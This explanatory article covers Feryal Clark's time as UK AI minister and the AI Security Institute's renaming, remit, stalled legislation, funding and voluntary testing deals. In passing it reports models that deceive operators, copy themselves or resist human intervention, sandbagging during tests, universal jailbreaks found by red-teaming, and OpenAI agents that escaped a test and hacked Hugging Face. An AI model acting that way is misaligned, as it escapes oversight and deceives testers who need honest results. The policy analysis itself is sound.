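# Feryal Clark on the AI Security Institute and international AI safety cooperation

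## Clark's post, the Institute and its change of name

Feryal Clark is a British Labour politician who has been the MP for Enfield North, in London, since 2019. From July 2024 to September 2025 she was Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliamentary under-secretary is the most junior rank of minister. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, ran the department, sat in the cabinet and made the major announcements. Clark was responsible for a portfolio under him and answered for it in Parliament.

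The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, the official page on Clark, lists twelve responsibilities. The AI Safety Institute comes first, followed by "AI transparency and ethics" and AI regulation. The list also includes cybersecurity, digital identity and the Copyright Tribunal. The same page dates the appointment to "Wednesday 9 July 2024", but the 9th was a Tuesday, so the date may be out by a day. The UK government's *Ministerial appointments* (2025), a running list of that September's reshuffle, includes Clark among those who left the government. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* gives 7 September 2025 as the date Clark's successor started. Kyle left DSIT for the Department for Business and Trade in the same reshuffle.

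Much of Clark's public record on AI policy consists of written answers. A member of Parliament submits a question in writing, usually addressed to the Secretary of State, and one of the department's ministers publishes a reply. Officials normally draft the text and the minister approves it. Which minister's name appears depends on how the department divides its work. The UK Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a feed of the department's replies, shows Clark's name on answers of 11 February 2025 about research into liver cancer, bile duct cancer and hepatitis. Clark's answers on AI are likewise good evidence of the government's agreed line on a given day, but weak evidence of what Clark privately believed.

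### A research body from the Bletchley Park summit

The AI Safety Institute, the first item in Clark's brief, was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (hereafter "the Institute", under either name). It is a government research organisation that examines frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in November 2023, around the time of an international summit in the UK. The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. The government's statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), listed fairness and bias mitigation among the points agreed, along with safety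 and human oversight.

The Institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safer, and passing information between governments, companies and the public on a voluntary basis. DSIT stated that the Institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Institute was part of DSIT throughout Clark's time in office. In July 2026 the UK government broke up the department and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

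### Kyle's announcement

Kyle renamed the Institute, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the UK had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). On 24 February he explained the change in a written statement to the Commons, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), which a minister repeated in the Lords, and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025). The committee published the letter on 12 March.

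All three texts describe the Institute as studying how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons and carry out cyber-attacks. The statement and the letter also list fraud and child sexual abuse, which Kyle raised in Munich as crimes already committed with the help of AI. A new criminal misuse team would work on such crimes jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle told the Institute to take a leading part in testing models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download and run) or closed.

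In Munich he also cited some of the Institute's findings to explain the emphasis. In 2024, for the first time, AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the Institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks designed to get round its safeguards. These findings are substantial reasons to study misuse, but they don't by themselves justify dropping other work.

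Kyle ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects for the Institute, but his wording shifted between the present, the future and the past. In his speech he said that the Institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", and in his letter to Onwurah that the Institute "will not focus on" such issues. The written statement says the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". In the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promises that the Institute's work "won't change", while the surrounding text speaks of a "reset" and a "revitalised" Institute. Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

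### Whether the priorities had changed

The founding paper is the obvious thing to check this against. DSIT named four areas that the Institute's early evaluations would probably cover:

- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning abilities that serve harmful as well as useful ends, such as help with cyber-crime, biology or chemistry
- societal impacts
- the security of the systems themselves, including how easily users can get round their safeguards
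- loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists human attempts to intervene

DSIT's list of societal impacts covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Its separate list of possible research projects included techniques for analysing training data for bias.

Kyle was right that weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the beginning, but "always" is wrong as a description of the whole remit, because the 2023 plan named bias more than once. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported on the day of the renaming that Sunak had said the Institute would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The taskforce that preceded the Institute had also recruited the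 researcher Rumman Chowdhury to lead work on societal impacts, according to the UK government's *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, a speech by Kyle's Conservative predecessor Michelle Donelan. The remit gained subjects as well as losing them. DSIT had mentioned cyber-criminality in 2023, but its four areas did not mention fraud or child sexual abuse.

Kyle's claim can be read more charitably. The founding paper was a plan, hedged with "likely", and is poor evidence of how researchers later spent their time. At a Royal Society discussion on 29 January 2025, two weeks before Munich, one panellist complained that the Institute focused too narrowly on existential threats and should broaden its work, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity* (2025). If that was fair, the Institute had moved away from social harms in practice well before Kyle formally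 removed them from its remit. But it cannot have abandoned them completely, because it had invited grant applications on these subjects, including the risk of AI reinforcing social biases when transport or emergency services use it, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in Fortune in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

Some topics under the 2023 heading of societal impacts remained afterwards. That list included manipulation and persuasion, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still featured a large experimental study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. The cut was to bias and discrimination, and it was narrower than some of the coverage suggested.

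The coverage was also wrong about loss of control. Meyer wrote that the renamed Institute no longer appeared to be concerned with "AI running amok". That was a reasonable inference from the press release, which doesn't mention the subject. But Kyle said in his Munich speech that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The written statement and the letter are milder, but in both Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people misusing them.

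Later ministers held to this. In *AI Security Institute*, an answer in the Lords that October, Lloyd (2025) included risks from autonomous systems in the remit. In December, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) told MPs that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base on risks of this kind, including loss of control. The government's use of "security" therefore covers much of what AI researchers generally call safety, and most of what ministers said after the change of name, Clark included, uses the word in this sense rather than only for ordinary crime and espionage.

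### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London that studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had earlier promised to deal with a range of harms through the Institute, and it was now unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction might turn the public against AI altogether. This warning challenged the government's own case, since Kyle was presenting the Institute as a way to build the trust on which adoption depends. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations.

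Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the new defence partnerships as a sign that the UK meant to use frontier models in military and intelligence work (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). Such models have security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the Institute investigating these risks, but worried that the systems would be approved after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

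When Meyer's article appeared, the government had not answered Fortune's question about who would monitor bias now. Kyle partly answered it on 24 February, when he said that DSIT dealt with bias "in other places". He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that funded new ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers and users claim. A day later, in a different context, Lord Vallance, a DSIT minister senior to Clark, told the Lords that the department's Central AI Risk Function keeps a register of AI risks to national security, the economy and society (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

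This only partly meets Birtwistle's objection. A competition for new methods and a register of risks are both useful, but neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias, as DSIT had planned for the Institute to do, and Kyle did not say who would take over that work. On 1 July, asked whether the Secretary of State had talked to developers about gender bias, Clark (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that DSIT had "recently concluded" the Fairness Innovation Challenge, after awarding just over £465,000 across four sectors. She presented this, reasonably, as an achievement of the assurance programme, but it left assurance as the only one of Kyle's two alternatives still running, less than five months after the renaming.

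### Clark on the name and the remit

Clark had no visible part in the renaming. The press release quotes only Kyle, Hogarth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Although the Institute was in her brief, Clark seems never to have explained, defended or criticised its new name in public. *Speeches by Clark*, an index of her Commons contributions on the website Beyond the Vote, has twenty entries between late February and late June 2025. Their subjects include online safety, animal experiments, motor neurone disease, a grant to the drug company BioNTech and the environmental impact of AI, but none of the debates was about the Institute.

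Clark came closest to commenting on the change of name on 5 March 2025, when the Institute opened its first grant fund under the new name. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, she said the money would go to "the toughest safety and security challenges in AI" and that AI needed "safety baked in from the start". According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's paraphrase, she had used almost the same phrase at the Royal Society in January and added that research into societal harms was under way, without saying whose. The March quotation suggests that she still used the word "safety" after the Institute dropped it from its name. But press offices write many such quotations, and this one may show only that DSIT's press office still used the word.

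An interview that month is better evidence of Clark's own attitude. In UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), she credited the Conservatives with founding the Institute but accused them of having spent "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and too little on practical uses. UKTN also quotes her complaint that "it only highlighted hypothetical outcomes" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. "It" probably means the Conservative government, though it could conceivably mean the Institute. On either reading, Clark disliked the tone of 2023, which is consistent with the renaming, although she was not commenting on the name.

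In late March, an MP asked about powers for the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". Clark's written answer of 31 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), referred instead to the AI Security Institute and the government's plans "to boost AI security", without noting the difference. By August she was also using the new vocabulary in conversation, describing the government's promised legislation as preparation for "AI security risks" in *There is a Real Opportunity Now* (Cullen, 2025), an interview for the magazine Entrepreneur.

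Two answers from July 2025 come closest to defining the Institute's remit. An MP had asked how it differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Kyle was pressing the Turing Institute to turn towards defence and national security, which risked making the two bodies look alike. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, answered on 10 July that the AI Security Institute existed to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied those risks and their possible impacts, and developed ways to reduce them. The Turing Institute had a wider role in research, training and encouraging public discussion. Clark confirmed that the Secretary of State had proposed a shift in the Turing Institute's remit, but noted that the Turing Institute was independent and was handling the change internally.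 She called the two institutes' work complementary.

Clark described the Institute broadly. She did not list weapons or cyber-attacks, and nothing in her wording would rule out research on bias or any other subject. The answer mentions national security only in connection with the other institute. Her wording is not evidence of dissent from Kyle, because she or an official had reused the Institute's standing mission statement for the central phrase, about equipping governments with a scientific understanding of risks. The UK government's official page for the Institute, *AI Security Institute*, still carried that statement in November 2026.

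By contrast, when an MP asked on 24 July what the Secretary of State was doing to raise awareness of the potential risks of AI, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with the government's optimism and then warned that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks". She gave three examples of how the government balanced the two. The first was the National Security Strategy of June 2025. The second was the Chronic Risk Analysis, a government assessment of long-term dangers published the same month, which she summarised as covering misuse, AI developing faster than safety measures, and disruption to society and the economy. The third was the Institute, for which she repeated the mission statement. None of these is a campaign to inform the public, so she left the question largely unanswered. The answer does show that the government was by then presenting AI risks primarily as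 security risks. It mentioned social disruption as part of a general risk assessment, not in its one line about the Institute.

Clark's opening line, "We are hugely optimistic about how AI will transform the lives of British people", was also stock text. In October, seven weeks after Clark left the government, Baroness Lloyd began her answer about the Institute with "We are hugely optimistic that AI will improve the lives of British people".

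## The promise to put the Institute into law

Clark's stock wording matters more in her answers about legislation, because MPs and journalists read those closely for signs that the government had changed its mind. In July 2024 ministers promised an Act of Parliament that would give the Institute a legal basis. Clark repeated the promise that October and, in different words, in January 2025, but had stopped mentioning it by the spring. Parliament had still not passed such an Act by December 2026.

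### Footing, powers and requirements

The debate conflates three proposals. The first is a statutory footing, meaning that an Act would set out the Institute's existence and remit. On its website, the AI Security Institute calls itself a directorate, which is an internal division of a government department. Ministers can rename, redirect, move or close a directorate without asking Parliament. The second proposal is statutory powers, which would let the Institute compel others to act, for example by handing over a model for testing. The third is binding requirements, which are legal duties on AI companies, for example to assess a new model's risks or report serious incidents.

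Parliament could give the Institute a statutory footing, create powers over AI companies, or impose duties on those companies, and it could do any one of these without the others. An Act of 2022 created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research and has no authority over companies. An Act for the Institute could be similar. Parliament could also create powers without giving the Institute a statutory footing. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers on security grounds, and the officials who examine the deals work in a Cabinet Office unit that no Act established. In the same way, Parliament could give ministers a right to demand access to AI models and leave the testing to the Institute's staff. An Act could also require companies to publish safety tests, with enforcement left to the courts or an existing regulator, without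 mentioning the Institute.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has blurred these differences in a policy brief. It proposes turning the Institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised "such a move from advisory to statutory body". The government had promised only a statutory footing, which is much less than making the Institute a regulator.

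### What ministers promised in July 2024

Labour's 2024 election manifesto committed the party to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out its plans for legislation, the new government said it intended to place requirements on those developers. Nine days later, Kyle said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that the planned law would also put the Institute "on a statutory footing, providing it with a permanent remit".

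Kyle called the proposals "highly targeted". They would create no new rules for people who use AI and would deal with "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He expected them to help growth by ending developers' uncertainty about regulation and strengthening public trust. A consultation would open "shortly".

Kyle promised to put the Institute into law and to place requirements on companies. He did not promise the Institute any powers, which matters for judging what Clark said later.

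### Clark's answers

Clark gave at least nine written answers on the subject between October 2024 and July 2025.

| Answer | What the MP asked | On the Institute | On new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 14 October 2024 | What steps Kyle would take to promote the safe use of AI | "We also intend to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing" | "binding regulations on the handful of companies" |
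| Clark, 14 October 2024 | When he would publish a consultation on a possible AI bill | Legislation "will strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute" | "a full public consultation shortly" |
| Clark, 17 October 2024 | What he would do to increase public confidence in AI safety | "These proposals will place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing" | "We will be consulting on these proposals shortly" |
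| Clark, 19 November 2024 | What role legislation plays in driving the AI assurance market | Not mentioned | "binding requirements on the handful of companies" |
| Clark, 15 January 2025 | Whether he would propose laws on AI safety and responsible development | Proposals "will place the AI Safety Institute on a permanent footing" | "new, binding requirements on the handful of companies" |
| Clark, 16 January 2025 | What DSIT was doing to regulate AI | Proposals "will strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute" | "targeted requirements on the handful of companies" |
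| Clark, 31 March 2025 | Whether the Institute should have regulatory powers, including oversight, testing and enforcement | "committed to supporting and growing the AI Security Institute" | "a public consultation in due course" |
| Clark, 8 July 2025 | Whether he would make pre-deployment testing mandatory | Its work "is so important" | "the Government will bring forward AI legislation" |
| Clark, 18 July 2025 | Whether he planned to give the Institute statutory powers | Not mentioned | None mentioned; "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" |

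### Whether this was a retreat

The commitment in the table seems to weaken steadily, from "statutory footing" to "permanent footing", then to "supporting and growing", and finally to nothing. I think this is roughly what happened to the policy, but the individual answers are less conclusive evidence for it than they appear.

The journalist Frank Hersey was the first to see a retreat from the promise of a statutory footing. On 15 October 2024, he wrote in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says* (Hersey, 2024), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, that Clark "appeared to step back" from it. Hersey was almost certainly describing Clark's answer about the consultation, in which she said only that the legislation would "strengthen the role" of the Institute. But Clark did not retreat that week, because she had repeated the pledge in full in her other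 answer of the same day. Two days after Hersey's article, she repeated it again, replacing "intend to" with "will".

The January phrase "permanent footing" sounds softer, because a body can be permanent without an Act, but it probably meant the same thing. The footing was to come from the legislative proposals, and Kyle had already used "permanent" in his July statement to explain the purpose of a statutory footing. A day later Clark returned to the October phrase, "strengthen the role". Officials seem to have had more than one standard paragraph and used them interchangeably.

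The count of answers is also inconclusive. Clark promised a footing of some kind in three of the six answers before the Institute's change of name and in none of the three after it. If each answer had an even chance of including the pledge, three omissions in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The questions had also changed. No MP in the table asked about a statutory footing, so Clark had volunteered it each time. The last three questions were about powers and compulsory testing, which the government had never promised. The phrase "supporting and growing" may come from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government-commissioned plan for AI and growth, which Clark had noted in January recommended "supporting AISI".

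The timetable is better evidence, because Clark's statements about it changed. In July and October 2024 the consultation was due "shortly". By the end of March 2025 it was due "in due course", a Whitehall phrase that commits nobody to a date, and the government was "continuing to refine its proposals". The work had slowed, whatever ministers still intended.

The most telling omission is in Clark's answer of 18 July to an MP who had asked about powers over the most advanced models. On 16 January, Clark had said that existing regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, meaning the particular setting where someone uses them. Clark had then described an exception for the few companies at the frontier, with planned requirements for them and a stronger role for the Institute. The July answer gave the same general rule but left out the exception.

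The answer is fair evidence that ministers would not publicly commit to giving the Institute powers, since a government that had decided to grant them would have had little reason to reply like this. It doesn't show that ministers had abandoned the bill. Ten days earlier Clark had said that legislation would come, and she still spoke of it in her Entrepreneur interview that August. It also doesn't show that they had decided against a statutory footing, which the MP had not asked about.

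In her answer of 8 July to a question about mandatory pre-deployment testing, Clark promised legislation to deliver the manifesto commitment and then praised the testing that the Institute already did. She did not say that the legislation would make testing compulsory, although her answer could be taken to imply it. The Institute's existing tests depended on companies' consent.

### What became of the pledge

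The consultation probably never opened. In October 2026 Narayan, Clark's successor, gave MPs a long list of the government's measures against AI risks that included neither a consultation on the 2024 proposals nor a bill to carry them out (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A month later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

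Narayan has not ruled out legislation. By the autumn of 2026 he was attending cabinet under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less open to the idea at the Labour conference soon afterwards. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

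John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. The argument also has little to do with the Institute, which mainly tests models that American companies have trained in America.

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary," but added that the government would not rely on law alone (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The only bill he offered MPs that day was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. He was considering whether to strengthen it, for instance by adding reporting of near misses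 involving AI. As he described them, these changes would not give the Institute a legal footing or powers.

Some MPs wanted to go much further. In September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of artificial superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

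The Institute's legal position in late 2026 was therefore much the same as when Clark took office. It had "no legal power to compel companies to share models" (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and only legislation could change that.

The Institute's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Public accounts of the letter are about the speed of AI progress. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Burnham's office described the letter as a briefing on growing risks. Neither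 account reports a request for legal powers, so it is unclear whether the directors raised the subject.

Burnham's own response relied on persuasion. He asked AI companies to be transparent and work with the Institute, offered them its evaluations, and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that testing before release should not be required by law.

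### The argument over legal powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose eleven members belong to the governing party, praised the Institute's work as "invaluable". But it found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the Institute sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The last problem is the hardest to solve by agreement, because a company that has cooperated fully up to that point can still release the model. The committee listed powers of access, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment as separate gaps in the law.

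The voluntary system also became harder to defend in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

Narayan had accepted part of this case. In his October statement, he told MPs that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. His speech the same day began with children working in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but these achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. The example supports his critics' case at least as well, because the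 1833 Act gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, and the Institute has no equivalent right.

Ministers' main argument against powers is that Britain might legislate "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models", as Reynolds told the BBC. He thought that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials feared that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

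This is a serious objection. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A company may also show a researcher things that it would hide from an inspector who could punish it. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but it works only if companies would rather comply than leave, and neither side has produced much evidence about which they would choose. Voluntary access is also insecure, since the White House interrupted it for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 even though there was no British law to provoke the interruption.

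Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the Institute less dependent on early access instead of making such access compulsory. Other national institutes already use Inspect, the Institute's free software for testing models, and it could become the standard tool. The Institute could also help set requirements for private firms that check AI systems, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the Institute's technical staff, and concede that the plan would need a political decision to widen the Institute's remit. The plan would do little about the committee's third problem, because better tools can't stop a company from releasing a model.

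The objections about access do not apply to a statutory footing. An Act that merely established the Institute and fixed its research remit would require nothing of OpenAI or Google, so it would give them no reason to withhold a model. Reynolds's argument therefore cannot explain why the 2024 pledge went unfulfilled. A likelier explanation is that Kyle had put the footing in the same bill as the requirements on companies, so the uncontroversial part stalled with the rest. A statutory footing would also have made it harder for ministers to change the Institute. Kyle could change its name and remit with a speech in Munich, but he would have needed another Act if Parliament had written them into law.

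## The Institute's money and its testing agreements with AI companies

Clark gave MPs several figures for public spending on AI, but she does not appear to have given the Institute's budget in any written answer. In June 2025, three months before she left office, the government's Spending Review set aside £240 million for the Institute. When Clark cited the Spending Review to MPs that July, she mentioned only the larger sum that included it.

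### Clark's figures and the Institute's budget

In October 2024 an MP asked what the government was doing to support AI research. Clark replied on 16 October that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, had allocated over £1 billion to it. She added that the Institute's Systemic Safety Grants Programme offered grants of up to £200,000 to projects that addressed AI risks, but she did not say how much the whole programme would cost. The Challenge Fund that the Institute opened in March 2025 had the same limit per project and a total of £5 million, according to the UK government press release.

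On 13 February 2025, Clark answered an MP's question about whether DSIT had received additional money for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. She said the plan was "fully funded under the current Spending Review", but also that the government had so far funded "parts" of it and that it would be wrong to speculate about the next review. These statements are hard to reconcile, since a plan isn't fully funded if its later stages await a budget decision. She gave no figures and did not say whether any of the money was new.

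An MP asked whether the government would fund research into the reliability and auditability of "non-deterministic" AI models used in national security, meaning models that can respond differently to the same input. Clark answered on 4 July, after the June review, that the Chancellor had confirmed over £2 billion for the Action Plan and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, and that annual public investment in research and development would reach £22.6 billion by 2029–30. She did not mention the Institute, although it tests the reliability of AI models and works with the security services.

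Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the Institute's £240 million was part of the £2 billion for the Action Plan. Highways Magazine gives the period for the £2 billion as 2026–27 to 2029–30, and DSIT's annual report (2026) lists the £240 million in its research budget for those four years. This averages £60 million a year, though the department may not spend it evenly. The £240 million is 12% of the Action Plan money and about a third of the maximum for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency will receive £1.2 billion, five times as much as the Institute.

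The £240 million starts in April 2026, after Clark's time as minister. In 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million in start-up money for the taskforce that became the Institute, but this is a poor guide to later annual spending. Spending in the years between is harder to isolate because the Institute was part of DSIT. DSIT's chart of its 2025–26 expenditure has no entry for the Institute and puts most of the department's direct spending under broad headings, such as £2,516 million for science and research.

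Bloomberg has called the Institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. DSIT reported that the Institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its funding pays for staff and computing but does not give it a right to see unreleased models.

### How testing works without legal powers

The Institute's staff can test a model before its release if the developer agrees to give them access. According to DSIT, the Institute has "access agreements with the major frontier developers". How much the Institute can learn depends heavily on the terms of access, such as how long staff have with the model and whether they can also test it without its safeguards. A company can refuse access, or grant it too late for anyone to act on the results.

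The staff then look for dangerous abilities. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the Institute's director at the time, described tests of what models can do in cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and a new set of tasks for detecting early signs that a model can copy itself. The Institute was also experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Sandbagging can give any tester, with or without legal powers, a falsely reassuring result.

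Staff also attack the model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Beaumont said that this work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The Institute passes such findings to the developer and helps to fix the problems. For companies, this outside expert testing is probably the most useful part of the system. However, Beaumont's account is the Institute's own, and he did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies had fixed before release.

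The company then decides whether to fix the model, delay it, or release it as it is. The Institute cannot stop the release.

The results are useful to the government whatever the company decides. Officials can learn from them about a new ability before criminals have access to it, and the Institute publishes some of its findings for others to use. But a warning protects less than a fix, because every hospital and bank then has to prepare its own defences.

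### The Seoul commitments

Some AI companies also signed safety commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 July 2025 an MP asked what Kyle was doing to ensure that the signatories honoured them. Clark replied on 7 July: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She said the Institute was talking to all major developers about implementing their "frontier AI frameworks", which guide the safe development of AI.

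In her answer, Clark stated an expectation and described a channel for discussion, but she did not say what would happen to a company that broke a commitment or who would decide whether it had. The government could have complained privately, criticised the company publicly, declined to buy its products or asked Parliament for a new law. It had no power to fine a company for breaking a Seoul commitment or to order it to comply.

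In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the Institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of these were already illegal, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Dodds's example is weak evidence against the Institute, because its tests concentrate on other dangers. It better shows the limits of relying on laws that apply when AI is used, since Grok had already made the images before anyone could enforce them.

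### What the government signed with the companies

When Kyle explained the Institute's new name to Parliament in February 2025, he said that working with frontier companies allowed the government to run scientific tests of new AI capabilities and their risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That month he also began signing memoranda of understanding with those companies. These memoranda set out intended cooperation and are not legally binding. They are mostly about things other than testing, though press coverage tends to treat them as part of the testing system.

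Kyle and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to improve how people find government information and services online. It also mentions scientific research, start-ups, supply chains and Anthropic's data on how people use its models. Its one point about the Institute is that the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The best-known result has been a project to build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build the assistant.

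The agreement with OpenAI followed on 21 July 2025. OpenAI (2025) named its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Kyle as the signatories. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in government and business, including in justice, defence and education. It also covers possible investment in the government's AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. Under its last section, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the Institute and joint research on safety.

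Beaumont wrote that the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all included "commitments to work with AISI", which is only loosely true. Anthropic's memorandum says that existing research will continue, and OpenAI's lists things that might happen. Both state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither mentions testing a model before its release, so either company could withhold its next model from the Institute without contradicting its memorandum.

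The agreement with Google DeepMind comes closest of the three to a written promise about testing, but it is no more enforceable than the others. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, and DSIT published it on 11 December 2025, three months after Clark had left, according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Its full title adds "and security", which the other two lack, and in it DSIT says the Institute will have priority technical access to the company's frontier models.

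The Institute signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time. According to the Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum provides for shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The company already let the Institute test its models. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, presented the new agreement as extending that work into basic research on safety.

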